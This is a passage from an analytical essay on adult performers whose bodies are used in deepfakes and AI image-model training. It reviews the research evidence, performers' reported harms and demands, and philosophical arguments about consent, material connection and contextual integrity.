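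Friedrich and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on data with different proportions of unsafe pictures, in nine categories that included nudity, violence and weapons. They then made 10,000 requests, 90% of them designed to elicit unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs was 20.6% when the data contained 96,000 unsafe pictures and 16.6% when it contained none. They attribute 1.8 points of the difference to nudity. Nude pictures made up 27.9% of the unsafe pictures, so about 27,000 of them account for about 180 extra unsafe outputs.

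If one performer had supplied 100 of those pictures, her equal share would be less than one output in 10,000. Repeating the training from a different random start changed the results by up to 0.4 percentage points, or 40 outputs in 10,000, so the effect of removing her pictures would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

Even after the researchers discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. They suggest that the model can assemble unsafe images from safe ones. If so, ordinary photographs of clothed people also help it draw nude bodies. However, the 13.6% covers all nine categories of unsafe content, some of which, such as weapons, don't require nudity. Nudity and sexual content were the categories most affected by the training data. Most of the training pictures also came from other image generators, so they showed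 real people's bodies only indirectly, if at all.

### Do nude pictures help with clothed bodies?

Nude pictures may also help a model draw clothed people, because they show how a hip joins the torso and how a waist bends, which clothes partly hide. If they do help, performers have contributed to many images that have nothing to do with sex.

The evidence people usually cite is Stability AI's decision to filter sexual pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter reduced nudity but did not eliminate it. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) gave the same 4,703 requests to the unfiltered version 1.4 and the filtered version 2.1, and a nudity detector counted 295 exposed female breasts in the images from version 1.4 and 154 in those from version 2.1. The versions also used different software to interpret the requests, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. *Image-Perfect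 Imperfections* (2024) also found that sexual content remained after filtering.

The complaints about anatomy concern a later model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which came out in June 2024 and drew badly deformed people, notoriously when users asked for a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reports that some users blamed Stability AI's censorship of adult material. Techzine calls this speculation and points out that an earlier model from the company did not have this problem. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports that in October the company admitted that the release "didn't fully meet our standards" and advertised version 3.5 with a picture of a woman on grass. In the statement quoted there, the company does not give a cause.

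The filtering explanation is therefore conjecture. Successive models differ in design and size as well as in their data, so fixing the problem in a later model does not show what caused it. The controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues does not support the explanation, because removing the unsafe pictures did not lower their model's scores for general image quality. But those scores do not measure anatomical accuracy, so a model could score well while drawing people with an extra elbow. Pictures in the nudity category also made up only about one in 300 of the training set, so removing them might have had little effect either way.

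A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes nude pictures, prompt both for clothed people in awkward poses, and count the misplaced limbs. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor the users who blamed the filter did that.

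## What harm do performers report, and what do they ask for?

Performers can't see AI training happen, so the harms they describe to journalists and researchers are mostly ones that they or their fans have seen, such as a copied scene or an imitation. Most of the evidence comes from press interviews, an academic study that predates today's image generators, and a project that a European sex workers' organisation ran itself. These sources are good evidence of what can happen to a performer, but they don't reliably show how often it happens.

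### Seeing your body under another face

Jennifer, the former performer who found a stranger's face on one of her old videos, told MIT Technology Review that it was as if she were wearing someone else's face as a mask. She was also troubled by knowing that she was "part of somebody else's abuse", and compared the experience to a new form of sexual violence. She wrote on social media that she had never seen anyone ask whether this might traumatise the person whose body was used.

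This complaint is different from piracy. A pirate who copies a scene costs the performer money but still shows her doing what she agreed to do. A face swap can use her body to humiliate someone else, and she could object to that even if the maker of the swap had paid for the original video. Some performers have both complaints. Silverstein, the adult industry lawyer, said the client who found a film star's face on her own video was devastated because "they took her body" and were making money from it.

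The motive can also be purely commercial. Fortune (2024) reported that someone running an Instagram account under another name was taking material from Carolina Samani, a content creator in Miami, replacing her face and using the results to sell porn. The new face seems to have been a disguise for the stolen material. Samani reported the account several times, but it stayed up for many months and disappeared only while Fortune was investigating.

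Anne Craanen, who researches gender-based violence at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in the UK, calls the effects of such images "embodied harms", meaning that material which exists only online can still injure a person physically and psychologically. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) mentions self-censorship and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Klein suggests that body dysmorphia might develop because a face-swapped figure looks almost right, which distorts how people see themselves.

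Most of the support for this idea comes from people whose faces appear in deepfakes. Craanen says they fall silent and withdraw from public life. Allison Mahoney, a lawyer who works with abuse survivors, told Klein that they can become depressed, anxious or suicidal, and that several clients had lost sleep or hair. Klein notes that people whose bodies appear have been studied less. Some of the same effects seem likely, since a performer also sees a figure that is partly herself. Being used to seeing herself on screen may or may not soften the shock. Laura, the British sex worker who found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity, told AlgorithmWatch that seeing it made her feel sick, even though she routinely posts sexual photographs of herself.

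### Imitation and fraud

After a fan lost $20,000 to an AI version of Tanya Tate, she learned that several other men had fallen for the same kind of scam. Some of them blamed her and posted false statements about her online. When she reported one particularly aggressive harasser, the police told her that he was exercising his freedom of speech. Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy told MIT Technology Review that other creators also get angry emails from fans cheated by scammers.

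Impersonation fraud harms both the fan, who loses money, and the performer, who loses the fan's trust and may have to deal with his anger. Adult performers are especially exposed because many of them sell conversation as well as video. A fan who pays a woman he has never met for her messages may be doing exactly what he does on a legitimate subscription site.

Octavia Red does not perform anal scenes, but told Klein she was "sure" that there were many deepfakes of her doing so. Klein does not report that Red had found one, but her suspicion is plausible. The buyer described earlier wanted one performer's face put into another's scene because the first performer didn't do that kind of scene. Red fears that people will watch such videos instead of subscribing to her sites, and that fans will come to expect acts she doesn't do. Choosing which acts to perform is both a matter of consent and a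 business decision, and a fake video overrides that choice. Rocket recalled an AI creator boasting that "AI girls will do whatever you want" and never refuse. The boast horrified her, especially if the models had been trained on real people.

### When the danger is exposure

AlgorithmWatch interviewed sex workers more broadly and used pseudonyms for them. For some, the main threat was that others would find out they did sex work.

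Kelly, a non-binary refugee in Turkey, did sex work for a while to get by and kept identifying details out of the advertising photographs. After an argument about politics, a colleague from the refugee community sent Kelly AI-generated nudes of Kelly and threatened to go to the authorities. An ex-girlfriend of Annie, a non-binary sex worker from Poland, sent nudified pictures to Annie's family and told them about the sex work. The pictures then spread online. The original photographs showed parts of Annie's house and neighbourhood, so people worked out the address, and Annie had to move and spent months without stable housing.

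A fake nude can harm even someone who sells real ones. In Annie's case, the fake pictures came with true information about work that carries a stigma and is a crime in some places. Kelly risked sanctions from the Turkish government and the international refugee authorities.

The workers also said they got little help. British police told Laura that they could not do much because the picture was AI-generated, so there was no way of knowing whether it was really her. Acquaintances asked her what she had expected when she posted that kind of content. Sex workers are not the only people who get these responses. Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro with no reported connection to sex work, heard much the same from her friends, and the police treated her as if she were overreacting. Most platforms ask for identifying information before they remove an image, which affects sex workers more because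 someone who works under another name may not be able to give it safely. All the workers interviewed said they had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise in their usual places.

The article compares groups of victims using 25 accounts. Ana Ornelas, who wrote it, is also a policy officer at the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance (ESWA). Her advocacy on the subject may have affected whose stories she heard, but it is no reason to doubt what Kelly or Annie said.

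### The European study

ESWA, a network of more than 100 organisations in 30 countries across Europe and Central Asia, published Varen's study at the end of July 2026. *Deepfakes and Sex Work* covers the technology's harms and benefits and what workers recommend. A colleague, Yiğit Aydınalp, drew up the concept and original design. Varen finalised the method, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the report.

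The study had two parts. The first was an anonymous online survey, ESWA's *Sex Work and Deepfakes*, with 30 optional questions that took about 15 minutes in total. ESWA's *Call for Participants* invited any sex worker living or working in Europe or Central Asia to complete it, in English or Russian, by 15 September 2025. Partner organisations shared the invitation, including National Ugly Mugs, whose *Research Opportunity* (2025) appeared on 28 August, less than three weeks before the deadline.

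The second part was interviews of about an hour, for which ESWA paid €30. ESWA sought adults currently doing sex work who had either been harmed by deepfakes or benefited from using AI-generated media. The interviews were to cover workers' safety, privacy and income, new forms of control and exploitation, how workers were using the tools themselves, and the legal and technical protections they needed.

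Interviewing only people who had experienced harm or benefit is a sensible way to find out what kinds exist, but it cannot show how common either is. The survey was open to everyone, but workers who belong to activist networks or already worry about deepfakes were more likely to see the invitation and answer it, and workers who read neither English nor Russian could not take part. The survey's percentages therefore describe only the people who replied. ESWA could not check who they were because the survey was anonymous, though few people whose work is illegal would have answered without anonymity.

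The study also covers sex workers in general, while the debate about bodies in deepfakes centres on adult performers. A sex worker who meets clients in person and advertises with a few photographs has less recorded material to copy than a performer does, so a figure for all sex workers could be well below the figure for performers.

The study is also not independent of AlgorithmWatch's reporting. Ornelas helped write the study's literature review and make the final edits, and her article also appeared in Tech Policy Press, as *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026), on 28 July, the day ESWA held its launch event. Where the study and the reporting agree, they should not count as separate confirmations. ESWA had earlier helped fund interviews with 52 European adults who share intimate images for work or pleasure, 23 of them sex workers. ESWA's *Toward Safer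 Intimate Futures* uses these interviews to make recommendations to platforms on image-based abuse in general.

### What worried creators before image generators

*I feel physically safe but not politically safe* (Soneji, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) provides an academic comparison, though its interviews date from the early pandemic and the autumn of 2021. The researchers spoke to 43 people who sold sexual content on OnlyFans, a subscription site. They recruited participants through social media, their own contacts and flyers in several US cities, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Twenty-four participants had done sex work before. Among those who disclosed their total earnings on the site so far, the amounts ranged from $135 to $332,000.

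Participants saw leaks as almost inevitable. Soneji and colleagues count a leak as both theft and the non-consensual distribution of intimate images, since it takes a paid product and shows a person's body to people she did not choose. But participants worried less about leaks and harassment than about the platforms, which could close their accounts or quietly hide their posts. OnlyFans has no internal search that would bring in new customers, so creators have to advertise on mainstream social networks, where sexual content is often against the rules. In August 2021 OnlyFans announced a ban on explicit content, blaming problems with banks. It then reversed the ban, but creators still lost subscribers and money.

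All 43 creators had taken at least one precaution before joining the site, compared with about a third of participants in an earlier study of creators who did not make sexual content. The 43 spread their work over several platforms, blocked people freely and censored their own posts to avoid losing accounts.

This evidence helps explain why performers judge any proposal against deepfakes partly by how it might affect their own accounts. But it doesn't measure reactions to generative AI, and creators interviewed today might rank the dangers differently.

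### What they ask for

Some performers ask for control over their own images. Samantha Cole, in 404 Media, describes the performer in a deepfake as someone who makes a living with her body and "carefully chooses who to share it with". Jennifer told MIT Technology Review that more rights over her image would be tremendously helpful. Rocket wants laws that stop people from using performers' likenesses to train and create AI.

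Some performers are seeking this control by contract. Citing The Economist, nss magazine reports that more and more of them are asking for clauses that keep their work out of AI training. The porn site Lustery has offered something similar of its own accord. It now promises in its contracts not to use AI to replace performers or create additional content without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers*. Other performers have licensed digital doubles of themselves, partly to get a contract saying they own the likeness. One of them, Rachael Cavalli, told Klein that she has no time to look for companies that misuse it.

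A dispute over who controls workers' intellectual property has led to a union drive at a legal brothel in Nevada. Salon's *Sex workers are fighting to own their likenesses in an AI world* (2026) reports that from May 2021 the brothel favoured hiring porn performers and online creators, and pressed its workers to produce content. Managers then presented a contract that would give them perpetual control of the workers' intellectual property. A worker who goes by Jetson is leading the union drive against it. The workers' objection would make sense without AI, but AI could make a perpetual right more valuable, because recordings might one day be used to generate new ones.

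Performers also want systems that remove abusive images without removing lawful work. The Take It Down Act, a US law, makes websites remove reported NCII within 48 hours, and Farid told Klein that people could misuse it by reporting consensual pornography as abuse. People who believe that pornography harms women in general may not see its removal as much of a loss, which is one reason performers do not treat every campaigner against deepfakes as an ally.

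Earlier laws have hurt them too. FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law against online sex trafficking, led to the closure of many sites that sex workers relied on, according to notes that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published from the launch of a report on sex work platforms. The closures included pages where sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients. More recently, many US states have required porn sites to check visitors' ages. SWR Data's *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income* reports on a survey of over 500 adult creators in autumn 2025, mostly reflecting the US and UK. Half of those earning $5,000 a month or less from adult work said their income had fallen, compared with 29.6% of those earning $10,000 or more.

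*European Sex Workers’ Rights Alliance*, a profile of ESWA by one of its funders, the European AI & Society Fund, reports that few sex workers know about the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to have reporting procedures. It also reports that many don't trust those procedures to keep their identity private.

These wishes are hard to satisfy together. A platform that removes images without asking who is complaining lets a hostile stranger take down a performer's own videos, but demanding proof of identity deters the workers who most need to stay anonymous. Digital fingerprints could partly solve this. A performer could register her recordings once, perhaps through a firm acting for her, and the platform could then match copies automatically. Rocket told Klein that the big social networks already have the technology and choose not to use it for this. But fingerprints match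 copied footage, so they would not help Red or Tate, whose problem is imitation.

A third demand is a say in the rules. WIRED reported that adult creators have appealed to the European Commission to include them in discussions about AI regulation. ESWA has lobbied on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act since 2021. The notes from Ofcom cite the EU's directive on platform work as an example of what can happen when nobody has sex workers in mind. The directive is meant to protect gig workers whom companies have wrongly classed as self-employed, but it does not mention sex workers.

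It is less obvious who should speak for performers. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association in the United States, says it protects the rights of both workers and businesses. The two groups have similar interests on many questions, such as banking and censorship, but their interests could diverge over AI training. A studio that owns thousands of recordings might profit from selling them to a developer, while the performers in those recordings would face competition from the AI.

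### Where workers disagree

Many adult creators use AI. Mashable's *Most adult creators use AI in their work, new data says* (2024) covers a survey by SWR Data in which 36% of adult creators saw AI as positive and 37% as negative. Those who used it were more likely to approve of it. MelRose Michaels, SWR Data's co-founder, said that adult creators were "more interested in an extra set of hands than they are a sixth finger" and that the results countered much of the usual story about them and AI.

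A creator may like AI as a tool and still object to someone copying her with it, so these figures do not show that a third of creators are content to have their bodies in training data. The survey is still evidence against the idea that performers as a group want the technology banned, and ESWA deliberately recruited people who had benefited from it.

One person's objections can also conflict. Paulita Pappel, who founded Lustery, complains that services such as ChatGPT censor sexual content, and that free AI services encourage people to think everything online should be free. But if those services stopped censoring sexual content, they would compete with Lustery much more directly.

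Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the work. A star can license her name and likeness, whereas a minor performer like Jennifer has little to sell and may still find her body in a deepfake. Jennifer told Klein she doesn't think she would have made porn if she had known what she now knows about technology. She now does in-person sex work, which she considers no safer but easier for her to manage, and she doubts AI will replace it.

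### How little anyone has counted

Researchers can count people whose faces or names appear on abusive sites. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in October 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. "Associated" is a broad term here, since only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Other results included pages that offered a tool beside a politician's portrait, and leftover search entries for content that may never have existed.

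Shultz and colleagues searched by name, so they missed performers whose bodies appear with someone else's face, as did the earlier counts of deepfake videos. No study described here estimates what share of performers this has happened to.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a reliable total of performers or other sex workers, and many of them would rather governments did not try to produce one. In July 2026 ESWA advised EU states not to estimate how many sex workers they have, because police or immigration authorities could later misuse the data. It wants governments to fund research by community organisations instead. The fear is reasonable for people like Kelly, but without a total, researchers cannot turn a number of victims into a rate.

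## When is an image still an image of the person whose body was used?

Jennifer, who found a stranger's face on one of her old videos, was sure the body was still hers. Philosophers who write about deepfakes have mostly asked what complaint the person whose face appears might have. Benn, a philosopher at the Australian National University, offers an argument that also covers the person whose body appears, even if nobody recognises her. Its premises build on one another, and the later ones are easier to doubt.

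Benn starts by asking why a person shown in a pornographic deepfake has a complaint of her own. The objection that pornographers abuse the people they film does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake without filming anybody. Critics also argue that pornography corrupts viewers, encourages violence against women or degrades women as a group. Benn has a good deal of sympathy for these arguments, but they are about viewers and third parties rather than the person depicted.

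### Consent to the act and consent to the picture

Benn's first premise is that making a sexual image requires its own consent, separate from consent to the sex. Whether an act is permissible does not determine whether photographing it is permissible. For example, a witness may give evidence in a British court, but photographing her there is illegal. It can also be right to photograph war crimes, even though the crimes themselves are wrong. Similarly, two people who have sex in a holiday flat have agreed to the sex, but not to being filmed by the owner's hidden camera.

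People on both sides of the argument about pornography can accept this. Benn assumes that adults can sometimes consent to appear in pornography, but adds that their consent may not make it permissible, since the pornography might still harm others. A critic of all pornography can therefore treat consent as a minimum requirement.

Benn's claim that sex creates a special demand for consent is more controversial. Räsänen, in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently judge sexual deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. This is awkward for performers, who often want others to treat their work as ordinary and its misuse as serious. But the two attitudes are at least partly compatible. Boxing is legal work, yet hitting someone who has not agreed to box is still assault. Benn's argument also doesn't depend much on the demand being special.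 She allows that other uses of a picture may require consent, such as advertising a product or illustrating a news story about obesity. Her argument needs pornography to require consent, which can be true even if a fake political speech also requires it.

### Two ways an image can be of someone

The second premise is that an image can be "of us" in two ways. One is that we are identifiable in it. Benn considers two common explanations of why identifiability matters, defamation and privacy, and finds both incomplete. Damage to reputation cannot be the whole problem, because a deepfake can be objectionable even if it shows only sex that nobody looks down on. Privacy doesn't fully explain it either, because altering a public photograph does not intrude on anyone's private life. Benn locates the remaining wrong in making a sexual picture of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

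The other way an image can be of someone is through a material connection, the causal link between a photograph and the person who was in front of the camera. This link holds even if nobody can recognise the person. Benn takes the term from the film theorist Mary Ann Doane and illustrates it with Susan Sontag's remark that most of us would rather have a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare than a splendid portrait of him by Holbein. The photograph would show less of what he looked like, but he would have been there when it was taken. Similarly, a photograph of someone's feet, or of her body from the neck down, is still a photograph of her, even if she could not pick it out herself.

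Benn uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that resemblance alone does not make something an image of a person. An ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so it has not depicted him. Similarly, if one identical twin appears in pornography, the other may worry that people will think she is the one shown, but the first can reply that nobody photographed her sister.

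The ant example shows only that a likeness needs some connection to the person. Performers' argument depends on the converse, that a connection can matter without a likeness. Photographs that show someone only from the neck down are better evidence for this. If a voyeur photographs up a woman's skirt, as in some of the ImageNet pictures, she has a complaint whether or not anyone could identify her.

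Benn's reviewers suggested two counterexamples. In the first, a photographer causes a picture as much as the person who poses for it, but nobody would call it a picture of the photographer. In the second, a couple have sex behind Benn's house and one of them leaves a swirled handprint in the wet paint on her fence. If Benn uses the print in a pornographic image, does she need that person's consent?

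Benn admits that no answer will satisfy everyone, but argues that a person's claim is stronger the more the image looks like them, and that even a slight resemblance gives them some claim. She thinks people may reasonably object to how others use such traces. Someone who posts photographs of tidy playrooms would be horrified to find them used as backgrounds for sexual images of children, and the owner of the handprint might object if a racist group adopted it as a symbol. She ultimately excludes causes that do not show up in what a photograph captures.

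That deals with the photographer, who is not in the picture. It works less well for the handprint, which is a visible trace of a hand. The smeared print seems to differ from a neck-down photograph in how much of the person's appearance it records. If so, a material connection matters only when the image preserves some minimum of her appearance, though far less than anyone would need to recognise her.

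### Does doctoring break the link?

The third premise is that altering an image does not break its connection to the person photographed. Benn points out that photographers have always altered their pictures. In the nineteenth century they combined negatives to get a properly exposed sky, and portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. A phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Adding a filter to a sexual photograph does not remove the need for consent, and Benn finds no sharp line between a filter and a deepfake.

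This argument is limited because light and heavy alteration can differ even if there is no sharp boundary between them. The examples show that light alteration preserves the connection to the person, and anyone who thinks heavier alteration breaks it has to explain why. Benn accepts that it can break. She thinks the link would perhaps be too weak to require your consent if someone took a single pixel from a photograph of you and used it as the basis for the skin colour in a sexual image. She leaves the exact limit for future research.

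She also has to explain why an innocent portrait comes to need the same kind of consent as a sexual picture. She adapts the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which material is pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography, so the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. A deepfake moves a portrait into a pornographic setting, and that change creates the need for this kind of consent.

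For the person whose body appears, that explanation is unnecessary because her footage was pornography from the start. It is also insufficient because she may have agreed to make that footage. Her complaint has to be that the face swap is new pornography, for which someone should have asked her consent again. Benn's principle implies this, since she thinks consent is necessary whenever anyone makes pornography of us, and again when anyone distributes it. But most of Benn's examples concern people who had never agreed to any sexual image, so she doesn't test the principle on someone who had.

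Most of us accept websites' terms without reading them, and those terms may give a company wide rights over our pictures. Benn also considers the objection that accepting such terms amounts to consenting to pornography. She replies that this agreement is rarely informed and often hard to refuse, and that sexual consent has stricter rules than other kinds. A relative may authorise surgery on an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to sex or pornography on another person's behalf, and arguably nobody can give open-ended consent to either.

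For performers, this would mean that a studio could own every right in a film and still be unable to consent on a performer's behalf to a new sexual image made from it, whatever release she had signed. That is a demanding conclusion, because film actors routinely give up control over editing, and someone who regards performing in pornography as similar work might expect the same rules to apply. A defender of Benn could answer that the performer accepted editing as part of the job, but not the use of her body to stand in for another woman's.

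Benn's last objection to her own argument is that it seems to treat deepfakes of adults and of children as equally wrong, because it faults both for lack of consent. She replies that adults can sometimes consent but children never can, that we may owe children special protection, and that her argument allows for other reasons to think deepfakes of children are worse.

### A swapped face and an erased tattoo

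When a face swap leaves the performer's body unaltered, the video's material connection to her is about as strong as in the original, and a tattoo may also make her identifiable. On Benn's account, the maker needs consent from both the performer and the celebrity whose face is used.

Some other theories are less favourable to the person whose body was used. Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that a deepfake can wrong someone even if it harms nobody and stays on its maker's computer. On this view, people have an interest in deciding who may use their face, voice and other identifying features to generate performances. In one invented case, a maker hires a body double to re-enact a porn actor's published scene frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The fake shows only what the actor really did and had already made public. Kirkpatrick holds that the maker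 still wrongs the actor, just as a creditor wrongs you by forging your signature on a cheque for exactly what you owe.

The cheque example explains why a performer can object to a fake that reveals nothing new about her. Kirkpatrick does not discuss the double, though, and the theory fits her case poorly. It protects a person's standing as the author of the performances others attribute to her. A face swap attributes the double's performance to someone else, so the double's complaint is closer to plagiarism than to forgery. Kirkpatrick's theory could perhaps be extended to cover that complaint, but Benn's already covers it because the double was in front of the camera. If the maker had told her about the swap and she had agreed, she would have no complaint under either theory.

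Suppose the maker erases the performer's tattoo. She becomes harder to identify, but the rest of the body is still a recording of her, so the material connection Benn describes is almost unchanged. Yet Benn also holds that a claim weakens as resemblance fades, so a maker could weaken the performer's claim by hiding whose body he used, which seems wrong. A better view would be that a recognisable performer has two complaints, one about the use of her recording and another about being exposed in it. Erasing the tattoo would remove most of the second complaint but leave the first unchanged.

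### A model of one performer

A personalised model can produce recognisable images of a performer without copying any frame. Of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, uploaders had labelled 2,975, or about one in twelve, as depicting porn performers.

Benn's argument applies fairly easily here. The performer is identifiable, and unlike Churchill's likeness in the sand, hers comes from photographs of her. Even if the model stores no exact copy of those photographs, its maker chose them to reproduce her. Her past work is not consent to the new images, which may show acts she has always refused to perform.

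Benn is less definite about a picture made to look like a real woman without using any photograph of her. She says in a note that she does not settle whether the maker's intention is enough of a connection, but her conclusion suggests that her argument can cover such a picture. If it can, intention can connect the picture to the woman without a photograph, so the material connection is not always necessary.

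Kirkpatrick's theory is strongest for personalised models. Kirkpatrick separates depiction from simulation so that the theory doesn't forbid too much. It allows you to show a stranger's photograph to your hairdresser, paint a celebrity from a public photograph, caricature a politician or fantasise about someone in a yearbook. On this view, a painter interprets the subject, whereas a deepfake program processes her features as raw material and manufactures a performance. The distinction is convenient, but it depends heavily on how the image is made. A skilled artist could paint a photorealistic sexual picture of a performer from her photographs, and the performer might object to it as strongly as to a deepfake. Benn can more easily support that objection, because she counts a photograph altered to look hand-drawn as still connected to the person in it.

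### A body owed to millions of pictures

Tests may find no trace of one performer's photograph in a general model's output. In a note on such models, Benn writes that if the chain between photograph and output never breaks, her argument could support objections from anyone whose images were used to train a model that then generates pornography.

One can reasonably argue that the link between the image and the people whose bodies were used does not break. The comparison with a single pixel is misleading, because someone who samples one pixel ignores the rest of the photograph, while training software processes the whole picture. Adding more people also does not seem to remove the need to ask them. If a maker built one figure from the bodies of three performers, he would need permission from all three. A rule that required less permission as the number grew would reward developers for taking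 more pictures. And although the model could work without any one performer's pictures, it would work much less well with none of them.

However, every alteration on Benn's list produces a version of an existing photograph, and a generated body is not a version of anyone's photograph. It resembles a picture that an illustrator draws from imagination after years of studying nudes, and few people think she needs consent from everyone she studied. If an unbroken chain were enough to require consent, a great many people would also have a veto. A wedding guest whose fully clothed photograph was used in training could object to any sexual image from the model, including one that an adult performer made of herself. Some people would accept that and conclude that nobody should make pornography with a model trained without permission. But the wedding guest's complaint seems far weaker than Jennifer's,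 and a theory should explain why.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the summary, Benn requires consent whenever "a person, their likeness, or their photograph is used to create pornography". In a face swap, the maker uses the performer's photograph and the result is an image of her. With a generated body, the developer may have used her photograph, but the result is not an image of her in any ordinary sense. Benn's case for the material connection is about what makes an image ours, so it does not by itself show that generating such a body requires her consent. The performer also needs the premise that nobody may use her sexual pictures to make other sexual pictures without asking, even if she appears in none of them.

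Rea's test suggests one way to limit that premise, which is to consider why a developer collected the pictures. The maker of a nudification app gathers photographs of bodies to produce sexual images. A company that trains on a large part of the web and tries to block sexual output has a different purpose. Performers would then have a good claim against the app's maker and a weaker one against the company, and the wedding guest's claim against the company would be weaker still. The drawback is that a performer would have little claim against a company whose users keep getting round its filters, unless tolerating those users counted as having the purpose of producing sexual images.

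Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe "frankenporn", which digitally fuses parts of different women into pliable characters who cannot consent to their depiction. They treat this as a form of objectification, an approach that does not depend on identifying whose bodies were used. The description suits a blended body well, but it leaves less clear who has grounds for complaint, because the character is not a person and the women may never learn that their bodies were used.

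### The body as more than information

*Body Doubles*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life, is mainly about the performers. It was written soon after FOSTA-SESTA passed in 2018, when deepfakes were mostly face swaps, and argues that deepfakes violate bodily integrity, a person's right to decide what happens to her own body. Lawyers and scholars usually describe sexual images as private information that has reached the wrong people, and the essay objects that this treats a body like a password.

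Victims' own words are part of the evidence. After thieves leaked her private photographs, the actor Jennifer Lawrence spoke of people "passing my body around". Other victims compared the experience to rape. The author also objects to the history of privacy, because courts have used privacy to shield violent husbands and society imposes it on women as a duty of modesty. Privacy offers little protection to a performer who has published sexual images, because a court may find that she had no reasonable expectation of it.

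The author cites *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, a 1967 Texas battery case, as a legal precedent. The court held that protection of the body extends to things closely connected with it, such as clothing or a cane. The essay adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's point that a blind person's cane becomes part of the body through which they feel. The author argues that a video through which she expresses herself can be part of her in the same way.

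This account explains the erased tattoo most naturally. It treats the erasure as one more thing that somebody did to the performer's body without asking her, whereas on Benn's sliding scale the erasure weakens her claim. The account also protects performers and celebrities on the same terms, since it does not matter whether the original image was sexual or private.

The comparison with the cane is weaker. The Texas court considered things in contact with a person at the time, and a blind person feels the pavement through the cane. Jennifer feels nothing through a video from around 2013, and acts through it only in the sense that she once performed in it. The testimony is also limited because it comes largely from people whose private pictures became public, whereas someone who sells recordings to strangers may think of them partly as products. And if a video were part of the performer's body,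 a studio that recut a scene against her wishes would be doing something close to assault. The essay avoids that result by objecting only when someone "fundamentally" alters a representation, but it does not say what makes an alteration fundamental.

### What a defender of contextual integrity would answer

The essay also criticises contextual integrity, a theory of privacy meant to avoid the idea that anything published is free for any use. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular settings. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the theory has since become perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

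Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A patient loses no privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but she does if the doctor passes them to her employer. Judging whether a flow is appropriate requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is one possible term, along with payment, confidentiality and legal compulsion. The same five things can be specified for a performer's video.

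| | Paid video | Copy taken for a face swap |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The performer | The performer |
| Sender | The performer or her studio | A pirate |
| Recipient | Paying viewers | The maker of the swap |
| Type of information | A recorded sexual performance | The same recording |
| Transmission principle | In return for payment | Without permission or payment |

Three of the five have changed, so the video's prior sale does not excuse the copying. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as only a presumptive violation, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She admits that established norms may simply suit the powerful, which is a concern in an industry where studios have often set the terms.

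A defender of contextual integrity could therefore reply that the theory meets the essay's requirements. It does not reward modesty or treat published images as free for any use. Calling a video information does not make it trivial, just as calling a diagnosis information does not make an illness trivial. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy, and the same act can violate both someone's privacy and her bodily integrity.

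The essay's criticism still has some force. Suppose a subscriber pays for a video, downloads it as the site allows, and swaps the face at home without showing anyone. All five entries can stay as they were in the first column. Only his use of the recording has changed. One could write a ban on alteration into the transmission principle, but that stretches a term meant for how information passes from one party to another. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that it may be necessary to add use as a sixth parameter, as her colleague Anupam Datta urged.

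In her later work, she compares the way analysts derive new data from old to a food chain, and argues that permission to hold the original data does not settle what anyone may do with the results. A shop that may record your purchases does not thereby gain the right to infer that you are pregnant. By the same reasoning, a developer who obtained a performer's pictures legitimately would still have to justify using them to train a generator of sexual images.

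But the shop learns something about a particular customer, whereas a blended body usually reveals nothing about any particular performer. It is therefore doubtful that personal information about her flows to anyone who sees the body. Nissenbaum sees a related gap in her own theory: its norms don't cover raw data such as mouse clicks, because such data seem to have no meaning. The same is largely true of a model's individual weights. The essay's theory doesn't solve the problem either, since it is hard to describe a body that belongs to nobody in particular as an extension of one woman's own.

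## Did the people depicted agree to this use?

Unlike most people in training data, many adult performers signed a release. A studio performer's release shows that she agreed to let the studio film her and sell the film. It is less clear whether that agreement covers training an image model.

### Four permissions

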